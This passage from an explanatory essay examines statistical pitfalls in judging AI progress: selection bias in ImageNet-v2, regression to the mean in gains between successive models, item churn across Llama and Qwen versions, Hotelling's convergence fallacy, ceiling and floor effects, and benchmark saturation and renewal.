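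Forty annotators would reduce the pool's share to 9%, but no finite number would remove it entirely. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the errors are all in the same direction and don't average out.

### Forty new opinions per image

Engstrom and colleagues then collected new opinions on all of ImageNet-v2 and part of the original test set, with 40 annotators per image. Old and new images appeared in the same grids, and the annotators could not tell which was which. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was 4.5 points lower, although it had earlier appeared to be 2 points higher. Both averages were higher than in 2019, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with good records.

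Next they estimated how accurate the models would have been if the frequencies had really matched. They gave more weight to the new images with high frequencies, so that the new set had the same mix of frequencies as the old one, and recalculated each model's accuracy.

| Correction | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the 40 new opinions | 5.7 points |
| The same, adjusted with the jackknife | 4.6 points |
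| Fitted model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

Forty opinions are still a noisy measure, so simple reweighting keeps a milder form of the original bias. The jackknife, a standard way to estimate such a bias, repeats the calculation with one annotator left out each time and measures how far the answer moves. The last method fits smooth curves to the true frequencies and to the way accuracy depends on them. By that estimate, faulty matching accounts for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop. Reweighting alone removes about half of the drop, while the last two points of the correction depend more on statistical assumptions.

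The correction also weakened the evidence that more accurate models were more robust. In the uncorrected data, each point of accuracy gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.13 points on the new one, so the gap narrowed slowly as models improved. After the correction, the figure was 1.01 ± 0.09, which is consistent with a constant gap.

### Why the old opinions could not reveal the problem

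Recht and colleagues had checked their match and it looked good, but the check used the same opinions that had decided which images to include, so it was almost bound to succeed. Similarly, nobody can tell which of the coins are fair by rereading the record of ten heads.

Engstrom and colleagues showed this with the 2019 data. They repeated the matching with only five of the opinions on each candidate and kept the rest aside. The chosen images averaged 0.71 on the five opinions used for matching, the same as the original set, but 0.69 on the opinions kept aside. In another experiment, they used four spare opinions to remove the weakest candidates before matching. The measured frequencies barely changed, yet models were about 3 points more accurate on the resulting images. If matching had worked, removing the weakest candidates first would not have changed accuracy.

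The 2019 data confirm the direction of the bias better than its size. Models were 20.8 points less accurate on the unmatched candidates than on the original images. Matching with five opinions reduced this gap to 14.0 points, and matching with ten reduced it to 12.2. Fitting the simplified model's formula to those three numbers gives a gap that levels off at about 9 points, well above 3.6. Engstrom and colleagues considered the old data too limited for a reliable estimate, and a curve through three points is weak evidence. Still, the 3.6-point estimate depends heavily on the new annotations.

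The direction of the error depends on where an image came from. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that if an original ImageNet image scores low on a new measurement, that score is probably an underestimate, because the image had to score well earlier to be included in the dataset.

Lists of AI failures need the same precaution. The run that put an item on the list can't also be used to estimate how often the model fails that item. For a fair baseline, a tester should rerun the old model on the listed items and compare the next model's results with those from the rerun alone.

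### People did equally well on both sets

The original team's next study, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), gave a reason to think that the models' weakness was real, though it did not dispute the statistics. The four researchers behind the 2019 paper and two colleagues measured how well people do on the two sets. Five of the six trained themselves on ImageNet's classes, including its 118 dog breeds, and then labelled 1,000 images from each set in shuffled order. An answer counted as right if it named any class in the picture.

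Each of the five people scored within one point on the two sets, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference, because a model trained on a billion Instagram images fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, while a person who started at 95.7% fell only to 94.8%. With 1,000 images per set, each person's change is uncertain by about two points, but all five changes were small. Three of the five had reviewed labels for these images months earlier, which might have helped them, but the two who had not seen the images did just as well.

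This result is compatible with the reanalysis. The trained labellers had a detailed guide and took a median of 26 seconds per image, whereas the online workers scanned a grid of 48. An image that hurried workers often overlook can be easy for a careful person and hard for a model. The models do worse on such images, and the faulty matching put more of them in the new set than in the old one. This made a specific weakness look like a general inability to handle new images.

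Members of the original team continued to treat the drop as real. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models and found that extra training data helped only a little, at best reducing the drop on ImageNet-v2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook that Recht co-wrote, still describes the models as transferring "surprisingly poorly" to the new images.

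CLIP, a later kind of model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, lost only about 6 points, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). That is less than the 8.1 points Engstrom and colleagues attributed to faulty matching in older models, so CLIP was probably less affected by images with low selection frequencies.

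Taori and colleagues also tested ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because one model, ResNet-50, had got them wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point on the original ImageNet went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A, compared with about 1.1 on ImageNet-v2. Anyone following only ImageNet-A would have seen a weakness vanish within a few model generations, while the same models' ImageNet-v2 results suggested a weakness that would last for years.

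### What might explain the remaining gap

Engstrom and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining 3.6 points also came from how people chose the images. Some annotators select images more readily than others, which adds noise that the researchers' model leaves out. Standards may also have shifted between the two rounds of annotation. The original images had passed both rounds, but the new images had passed only the later one.

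The photographs themselves may differ too. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) notes that some of the new images date from 2012 to 2014, later than any in the original set, and conjectures that Instagram-style pictures had become more common by then. In the "dining table" class, for example, the new set has more people posing for the camera.

The number of objects in a picture may also have contributed to the drop. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite an estimate that 34.4% of the new images have more than one valid label, against 30.0% of the old ones. Ordinary scoring accepts only one label per image. When Anzaku and colleagues allowed 315 models as many guesses as an image had valid labels, the accuracy gap between the sets shrank substantially. Matching would not have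 removed this difference, because the instructions told workers to tick an image regardless of what else was in it. But multiple labels can't fully explain the original drop, since the models in the human comparison still lost 5 to 8 points when any valid label counted.

Some of the labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet-v2 and found 726 images that all of them got wrong. According to an independent human relabelling, 67% of these were mislabelled, so mislabelled images that every classifier got wrong make up nearly 5% of the new test set. The share in the original set is about 2%, although that number comes from a different relabelling with its own rules. Noisy selection would produce such a difference, because a mislabelled image that ten workers happened to approve is an extreme case of an overrated image. The correction for selection frequency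 has therefore probably accounted for part of the difference already.

Guo also looked at the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed. Models not used to select these images got 23% of them right. On the 265 images whose labels passed a check against the relabelling, they got 45% right, so they still missed more than half even when the labels were sound.

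## Which tasks gain and which lose between successive models

A tester has to follow all of a model's tasks from one model to the next to see whether the weak ones are catching up with the strong ones. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Vance (2022) did this with published scores for three language models, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. Vance wanted to know whether a task that had just improved quickly would continue to do so.

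Gopher came in several sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each task, Vance compared the gain from a small Gopher to the 7-billion-parameter version with the gain from there to the full 280-billion-parameter model. The two gains had almost no correlation across tasks in either of two large collections of tests. Gains up to Gopher also did not predict gains from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the first gain explained about 4% of the variation in the second, a correlation of about 0.2. Among the smallest Gopher models, the correlation was negative, so tasks that gained more in one step tended to gain less in the next.

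### What noise does to successive gains

Vance had expected a positive correlation, because easy tasks should rise quickly at every step and hard ones slowly. Noise has the opposite effect. If the middle model has a lucky score on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. Suppose that each task has a true gain g, the same in both steps, and that the three models' scores contain independent errors e₁, e₂ and e₃:

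first gain = g + e₂ − e₁

second gain = g + e₃ − e₂

Let S be the variance of g between tasks and N the variance of each error. The two gains share g, which adds S to their covariance, and they share e₂ with opposite signs, which subtracts N. Each gain has a variance of S + 2N, so:

correlation = (S − N) / (S + 2N)

If every difference is noise, S is zero and the correlation is −0.5. It rises to zero when S equals N, and to 0.5 when S is four times N.

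The correlation between successive gains covers all the tasks. Where it is negative, the tasks that gained most in one step will tend to gain less than average in the next. This holds even though nobody selected the tasks for large gains, which was one commenter's reason for doubting that regression to the mean applied.

Vance argued that noise could not explain the results, because very noisy scores would give a negative correlation and the observed correlations were close to zero. Real differences between tasks could cancel the noise, but it seemed unlikely to Vance that they would cancel it exactly every time. Another commenter replied that a value near zero meant there was about enough signal to offset the noise. The formula supports this reply, because the cancellation doesn't have to be exact. With about 60 tasks, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.25 in either direction,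 and any ratio of S to N between 0.4 and 2 gives a true correlation within 0.25 of zero.

Other replies pointed to small samples, since many of the tasks had only about 100 questions. One commenter argued that adding tasks helps less than it seems to, because the scores all come from the same few trained models. If a model's training happened to go well, that affects many of its scores at once.

Floor effects could also hide a pattern. The smaller Gophers scored close to 25% on four-option questions, which is what guessing would give. Suppose two small models guess on tests of 100 questions each, and the next model makes real gains that vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points. The first gain is pure noise, and its correlation with the second is only about −0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero with 60 tasks. Vance tried to remove floor effects by subtracting the lowest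 score and stretching the ends of the scale, and the correlation stayed at zero. This is some evidence against the floor explanation, but rescaling can't recover differences between models that were both guessing.

The assumption that each task gains at a steady rate may also be wrong. Several commenters suggested that performance on a task stays flat, climbs steeply and then levels off. If the climb is short compared with the gap between two models, a task will usually make its whole gain in one step. If a third of the tasks jump in the first step, another third in the second, and the rest in neither, the correlation between the two gains is −1/2, the same as for pure noise, even though every score is exact. A negative correlation between gains therefore does not prove regression to the mean, and a zero correlation does not rule it out. Distinguishing regression to the mean from real jumps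 requires measuring the noise directly.

### Two thousand questions, ten times each

Cacioli used repeated runs to compare Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. The ten-run scores had a reliability of about 0.97 or more for every model. Cacioli identified which items had changed with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. The index is the change in an item's score divided by the typical size of the error in such a change. An item counts as changed if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

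By that standard, churn, the share of items whose result changed in either direction, was 21% for the Llama pair and 28% for the Qwen pair. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points. (The Llama figure is uncertain. A churn of 21% means 426 items, but the paper also lists 321 gains and 270 losses, which would make it 30%.)

The index is less reliable for items with success rates near 50%, because it uses one cut-off for all the items in a pair. For Llama, that cut-off is two answers in ten. An item with a steady 50% success rate would differ by at least that much between two sets of ten runs about half the time, so many of the smaller Llama changes could be noise. However, Cacioli reports that separate cut-offs for different levels of difficulty produced even more changes. The larger changes are also hard to dismiss as noise, because half of the changed Llama items moved by five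 answers or more, which an unchanged item would do at most about 4% of the time.

The changes also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 gained in economics, law and psychology but lost in physics, with about two gains for every three losses. Qwen 3 gained in economics, physics and psychology but lost in law. Changes on individual items were only weakly correlated between the two pairs (0.11). Someone who chose Llama 3.1 over its predecessor for its higher overall score would have got worse results in physics.

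Cacioli takes these subject differences as evidence of real changes in training, arguing that regression to the mean does not depend on the subject. This is only partly right, because if Llama 3 happened to be unusually good at physics for a model of its kind, its successor would tend to do worse in physics even if the training recipe stayed the same.

Cacioli also ran a permutation check, shuffling the labels "old version" and "new version" a thousand times to see how many gains and losses would appear by chance. Qwen's 306 gains just passed the chance limit of 299, but its 254 losses did not. Cacioli reports that both of Llama's counts passed a limit of 229, but Llama's 426 changed items consist of about 220 gains and 206 losses, both below that limit. The limits for both models are almost exactly what random label swaps would produce given the number of items that changed. Swapping labels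 turns gains into losses without altering that number, so the check appears to test only whether one direction outnumbers the other. The high reliability is much better evidence that the churn is real.

### Mistakes from comparing single runs

Most comparisons between models run each question once. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared single runs at temperature 0 with the ten-run results. The single runs showed a change on 329 items, but 83 of those (25%) had not reliably changed in the ten-run results. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 items (42%) that had reliably changed. The 83 items that showed a change only in the single runs are about 5% of all unchanged items, although the paper's abstract gives that share as 25%.

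Some of the disagreement may come from the temperature of 0.7 used in the ten runs. A model can also go from 10% to 40% on an item without changing its most probable answer. Three runs per item would raise the reliability to about 0.9 with little extra compute. Repeating the whole test later is a further safeguard. When Yang and Wang did this, Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 nearly disappeared.

### How much of the pattern is regression

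In both of Cacioli's pairs, items the older version scored low on mostly improved, and items it scored high on mostly got worse. Among Llama items that the older version answered correctly in at most two of ten runs, 163 improved and none declined. Among those it answered correctly in at least eight, 105 declined and none improved. Cacioli describes this as consistent with "regression toward the middle".

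Run noise can explain very little of the movement, because the ten-run scores are so reliable. Most of it must come from differences between the two versions.

The scale explains part of the direction, since an item that is always wrong can't get worse. Cacioli's choice of items also exaggerates the pattern. The analysis left out items that both versions always got wrong or both always got right, because they showed no change. An item that Llama 3 always got wrong therefore stayed in only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once. Llama 3 was always wrong on 906 items and always right on 524. Of these 1,430 items, the analysis excluded 1,048 and kept 382, all of which had moved towards the middle. Those 382 make up 40% of the 952 items analysed. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 368 of 652, or 56%.

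Putting the excluded items back makes the shares much smaller. The published totals don't include a count of exclusions at each end of the scale, but they limit the possible range.

| Pair | Score in the older version | Reliably changed, as published | Reliably changed, exclusions restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 0 to 2 out of 10 | 36% | 14–17% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 8 to 10 out of 10 | 56% | 15–20% |
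| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 0 to 2 out of 10 | 83% | 21–24% |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 8 to 10 out of 10 | 81% | 20–23% |

About one in six or seven weak items improved reliably in the Llama pair, and between a fifth and a quarter did in the Qwen pair. Similar shares of the strong items got worse.

Some of this movement probably comes from model idiosyncrasy. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measured it in BERT by repeating the last stage of training with a different random start. ("Regression" in the title is the software term for a lost ability, not regression to the mean.) On four language tests, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but between 2.3% and 4.2% of all items went from right to wrong. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 reliably lost more, 10% to 13% of items. Nobody has retrained Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5 for comparison, so we can't say how much of their churn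 a new random start would have caused.

### Why the worst can improve while the spread stays the same

The rise in weak items and the fall in strong ones do not by themselves show that jaggedness is fading. Economists have several times mistaken this kind of pattern for convergence. In *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), a long study of business profits and expenses, Horace Secrist sorted firms into groups by their first-year results and followed each group's average. The best groups declined and the worst improved, so firms seemed to be converging on mediocrity.

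In a review of the book that year, the statistician Harold Hotelling called the apparent convergence a fallacy caused by the grouping. If Secrist had sorted the same firms by their results in the last year, the group averages would have moved apart over time. Hotelling wrote that the right test was whether the variance among individual firms kept falling. A follow-up letter (Hotelling, 1934) added a theorem that if the variance among individuals stays constant and the correlation between successive years is r, the variance among the group averages shrinks to r² times its first value. Hotelling remarked that a mathematical result like this did not need a costly study of businesses to prove it.

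The same arithmetic applies to test items. Suppose a model's scores on many items have a standard deviation of 10 points, its successor's scores have the same average and standard deviation, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.7. Items that scored 20 points below average in the old model will score, on average, 14 points below in the new one (0.7 × 20). These items gain six points on average, while items that were 20 points above average lose six.

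The overall spread is still 10 points because items also scatter around their new averages. Those that started 20 points below average now have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so some are close to average and others are further behind than before. Some items that started near the average have fallen to the bottom. The total variance is still 100, with 49 (0.7² × 100) from the group averages and 51 from the scatter around them. A report that followed only the old model's worst items would show steady recovery, even though the new model is just as uneven as the old one.

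The Qwen pair was close to this example. The average size of the changes implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 between the two versions' item scores. With that correlation, a weak item's score should move about a third to a half of the way back to the average, even if the spread of scores doesn't change. Run noise alone would account for about 1% of the distance.

Cacioli's published figures also make it possible to estimate the spread itself. For right or wrong answers with an average accuracy of a, the total variance of a single run is a × (1 − a). If a single run has reliability R, the standard deviation of the items' true success rates is:

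√(R × a × (1 − a))

| Model | Accuracy | Reliability of a single run | Spread of true success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37.0% | 0.780 | 43 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 38.6% | 0.735 | 42 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 44.9% | 0.894 | 47 points |
| Qwen 3 | 47.7% | 0.958 | 49 points |

The spread hardly changed in either pair, and in the Qwen pair it may have grown slightly. Weak items improved in both, yet neither newer version was clearly more even than the one it replaced. (This measures how much success varies from question to question. It doesn't allow for some questions also being harder for people, as the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues does.)

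### Countries that seemed to catch up

People were still committing the fallacy decades after Secrist's book. In *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, Friedman (1992) found it in a book on whether productivity in rich countries was converging, and in a review of that book. Both pointed out that the countries furthest behind in 1950 grew fastest between then and 1979. Friedman plotted the same growth rates against productivity in 1979 instead of 1950. Japan and the United States still showed convergence, but the relationship almost disappeared among the other countries.

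The book also showed that the spread between countries had fallen over time, so it was right to conclude that they had converged, though some of its evidence was worthless. Economists had been treating faster growth in countries with low starting incomes as a sign of convergence. Quah (1993), in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, proved that this pattern, or its opposite, can occur while the overall distribution of incomes stays the same. A more direct analysis in the paper found that countries tended to move apart.

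Friedman passed on a caution from the economist Moses Abramovitz that Hotelling's test, which compares spreads, assumes the same measurement error in both years. Better economic data could by itself have produced much of the apparent convergence between 1860 and 1940. A tester who ran an old model once per item and a new one ten times would also produce apparent convergence, because the new model's scores would contain less noise and therefore vary less.

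### Looking back from the newer model

Friedman's reversed plot suggests a simple check. After seeing how the new model does on the old model's failures, a tester lists the new model's own failures and looks up how the old model did on them. In the example with a correlation of 0.7, items that are now 20 points below average used to be 14 points below. This backward comparison alone would suggest that weak tasks were getting worse, while the forward comparison alone would suggest that they were recovering. The two apparent changes are the same size because the spread of scores has not changed.

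If the spread really shrinks, the two directions no longer match. Suppose the standard deviation falls from 10 to 8 points while the correlation stays at 0.7. From the old model to the new one, an item keeps on average 0.7 × 8/10, or 56%, of its distance from the mean. From the new model back to the old one, an item's old distance was on average 0.7 × 10/8, or 87.5%, of its new distance. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.64, and the square root of that, 0.8, is the ratio of the new spread to the old. This calculation needs both figures because neither shows the change in spread alone.

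When answers are marked right or wrong, the same check shows how much new failures offset progress on old ones. Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of small open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, using 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test that Cacioli also used. They published how many of the older model's right answers the newer one lost and how much accuracy changed, so the number of old failures that the newer model fixed can be calculated.

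| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Old model's failures that the new one got right | New model's failures that the old one got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.6 | 13% | 13% |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | +1.8 | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | +2.1 | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | +8.2 | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | +14.2 | 30% | 13% |

Retesting Llama 3's failures on Llama 3.1 would have shown 13% of them gone, although overall accuracy had fallen slightly. The two Qwen updates look almost equally good on the old failures, with 24% and 26% gone, but one raised accuracy four times as much as the other, a difference that appears only in the last column.

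All five newer models lost 25% to 29% of their predecessors' correct answers, even Gemma 2, which was far more accurate overall. Run noise can't be the cause, because Sheng and Lu ran every model at temperature 0. Many of the lost answers had probably been lucky guesses. When Sheng and Lu compared lost answers with kept ones, the older model had been less confident in the lost answer in 74% to 84% of the comparisons. On harder mathematics problems, where a model has to work out an answer instead of picking one from a list, the figure was only 55% to 70%. Guessing explains less of the loss there, but Mistral v0.3 still lost 55% of its predecessor's correct answers in mathematics while its overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

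Some losses persist in newer commercial models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite misjudged 5.7% of the cases its predecessor had got right, although it was better overall. In the same study, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, whereas moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Together, these figures imply that Llama 3.1 made about 19% more correct judgements than Llama 3 on this task.

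### A spread that did narrow

Hotelling's test can also support the view that unevenness is fading. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six successive Gemini models nine tests adapted from a standard human intelligence test, covering vocabulary, memory for strings of numbers and letters, and visual puzzles. The researchers did not use model failures to choose the questions, but they built the tests after finding that earlier models were strong on language and very weak on pictures. Their published scores give the following spreads.

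| Model | Average score on the nine tests | Standard deviation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% | 21 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 21 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 18 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 16 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 93% | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 9 points |

Abramovitz's caution applies here because most of the tests had only 18 to 49 questions and chance affects scores near 50% more than scores near 100%. Subtracting the expected contribution of chance lowers the first figure from 20.6 to 18.5 and the last from 8.6 to 8.1, so most of the narrowing remains. Some of that remaining narrowing must be a ceiling effect, since four of the nine tests had reached 100%. Without those four, the spread still falls from 27 to 10 points, but the vocabulary test started at 96% and had almost no room to rise.

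Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, describing models' grasp of visual scenes as largely stagnant, and suspect a basic limit in how the models are built. Models improved most slowly on a test in which they must identify the essential thing missing from a picture. Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash both scored 53% on it, but Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 69% and 3.1 Pro 80%. Each score is uncertain by 10 points or more, so the timing of the rise is unclear. As in the 2022 data, a period without progress on a task was a poor guide to how the next models would perform.

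## Saturated benchmarks and the harder tests that replace them

Four of the nine tests in the Gemini study ended at 100%, a score no later model can beat. Scores on popular AI tests, or benchmarks, often reach a ceiling like this. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks to find out how common this is and which tests last longest. They drew candidates from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those with clear scoring rules and reasonably current results, and added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages.

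By their definition, a benchmark is saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well short of that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate the field again. To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compared the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark:

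saturation index = exp(−((best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference)²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

This index covers only half of the definition, whether the top models are close together. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have stagnated below the true ceiling. Faults in a test can also cause a plateau. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rejected some correct solutions.

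The count of 29 also depends on a choice about test size. To stop a few huge tests from dominating the analysis, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model gets 55% on a 2,500-question exam and the fifth-best gets 50%. With all 2,500 questions, the gap is 3.5 times its standard error and the index is practically zero. If the exam counts as 50 questions, the same gap is half its standard error and the index is 0.78. When they counted every question, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The order is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of all benchmarks have saturated.

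### Which tests last longer

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were highly saturated, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years. This difference is small enough to be chance, but the sample may also understate the effect of age. People seldom update the results of a test that models solved long ago, so the old benchmarks that qualified for the sample probably stayed difficult for unusually long. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

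Private benchmarks, which hide their questions so that developers can't train models on them, showed similar saturation to public ones. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit from hiding the questions. Even if none of those four had been saturated, chance alone would produce such a result about 6% of the time.

Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard as examples of tests that have lasted. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks chosen from a larger collection because earlier models had done worse on them than the average human rater. It may have lasted partly because this selection made scores start far below the maximum.

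### How a ceiling makes ability look more even

A ceiling also hides differences between one model's skills. This is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a model has log-odds of 2 in geometry and 4 in spelling, which means that it scores 88.1% and 98.2%. Its successor gains 2 on both and scores 98.2% and 99.8%. The difference in log-odds is still 2, but the gap in scores has fallen from about 10 points to under 2, so on a chart of percentages the jaggedness would seem to have almost gone.

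It doesn't follow that log-odds are the right scale. They come with a model of how ability produces right answers, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrow from educational testing:

log-odds of a right answer = a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%. This is an assumption that can't be proved from the scores, because other curves can fit test results about as well but lead to different conclusions about the two skills in the example.

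| Scale | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 10.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Normal curve (standard deviations) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Log-odds | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 1.89 | 1.98 |

The best scale depends on what people want from the model. Someone who sends it 1,000 separate questions of each kind used to get 101 more wrong answers in geometry than in spelling, and now gets about 16 more. For that person, the model has become more even. But the gap has grown for someone whose job takes 100 steps and is ruined by one mistake. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of finishing the job rises from almost zero to 16% in geometry and from 16% to 78% in spelling, so the gap grows from 16 percentage points to 62.

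Tests also measure the remaining differences poorly when scores are near the ceiling. In the formula that Hofmann and colleagues use, the information a question gives about ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. So a tester needs about 13 times as many questions when p is 98% as when it is 50% to get the same precision. Errors in the answer key also make scores less accurate, because they keep even a perfect model below 100%.

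### A floor hides differences too

At the bottom of the scale, skills with log-odds of −6 and −4 score 0.2% and 1.8%, and both look like failures. If the test has four options per question and the model guesses at random on questions it can't solve, the scores become 25.2% and 26.3%, which are too close to distinguish on a test of ordinary length.

Now let both skills improve by the same amount, 5 units of log-odds, from each model to the next. (These figures leave out guessing.)

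| Model | Weaker skill | Stronger skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| Second | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Third | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points |

Jaggedness measured in percentages appears and then disappears, even though the two skills stay exactly 2 units apart. A researcher who started testing with the second model would only see it disappear.

Giving each model questions of suitable difficulty is one way to avoid both ends of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues propose a method that chooses each new question to be as informative as possible, given the answers so far, and reports an estimate of ability instead of a percentage. They tried it on saved versions of six models from different stages of training. On a saturated test, scores stop rising as training continues. With 50 questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and measured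 performance was 0.86, compared with 0.62 for an earlier way of choosing 50 questions. The method can't measure ability beyond the hardest questions in its collection, so models that reach that level need harder ones.

### How new tests keep weaknesses in view

Researchers have been replacing solved tests for years, a process *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls a treadmill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives the early example of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that followed GLUE after scores neared the maximum. When the best models bunched together on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, researchers introduced the harder MMLU-Pro. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam as part of the same pattern, but cautions that they have different aims and can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty.

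Developers then stop reporting scores on the old tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers reported no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test on which the top models also score very highly. The paper notes that a company may leave out a score for reasons of cost or strategy, so a missing score doesn't prove that a test is saturated. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) also found that benchmarks widely regarded as saturated had become rarer in developers' recent reports.

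Retiring solved tests makes sense for comparing the latest models, but it pushes the impression of jaggedness in the opposite direction from a ceiling. Suppose a model's log-odds of success on three tasks are −3, −1 and 1, and each new model gains 2 on every task. One group of researchers keeps the same three tasks, while another retires any task on which a model scores above 90% and replaces it with one on which that model scores 5%.

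| Model | Scores on the fixed set | Scores on the renewed set |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5%, 27%, 73% | 5%, 27%, 73% |
| Second | 27%, 73%, 95% | 5%, 27%, 73% |
| Third | 73%, 95%, 99% | 5%, 27%, 73% |
| Fourth | 95%, 99%, 99.9% | 5%, 27%, 73% |

Researchers who tested the four models on the fixed set could report that the gap between the best and worst tasks had shrunk from 68 points to 5, while those who tested the same models on the renewed set would find each model as uneven as the last.

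The fixed set measures whether the weaknesses known at the start are gone, while the renewed set measures only whether testers can still find weaknesses in the current model. Persistent testers can find some in any imperfect model.

If jaggedness were really fading, the weak tasks in a fixed set would gain more than the strong ones while all of them were still well away from the ceiling and the floor. The scores of the last few Gemini models have this ceiling problem, although their spread also narrowed among the tests that had not reached 100%. Convergence would be clear if, for example, a weak task rose from 5% to 73% while a strong one rose from 73% to 88%, because the weak task gains more on all four of the scales compared above.

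If jaggedness were fading, a renewed test set would still contain low scores, but questions that produce them would be harder to find. Specialists needed roughly five attempts for each question that defeated the models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam. If equally skilled people needed fifty attempts per question against a 2026 model, that would be good evidence of progress.

If jaggedness faded, the kind of task on a renewed set would also change. Designers would run out of tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, and would be left with tasks that are hard for both. Most people would fail Humanity's Last Exam, so a model's low score on it isn't evidence of jaggedness, in the sense of failing at tasks that seem no harder to people than the ones it can do. Failing the puzzles in ARC-AGI is better evidence, because ordinary people can solve many of them.

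Researchers could instead measure how quickly each new benchmark saturates. *EvalSafetyGap* leaves open whether benchmarks are saturating faster, because answering that would require a definition fixed in advance, dated scores and margins of error. Another option is to renew a test by date. LiveBench, for example, draws on recent questions, which limits memorisation without requiring that current models fail them. Its scores could track a trend as long as its makers kept the difficulty steady.

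### Publishing the best of many tries

New benchmarks overstate models' weaknesses when their makers select for failure, and published scores have the opposite bias when developers select for success. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, which is similar to a chess rating.

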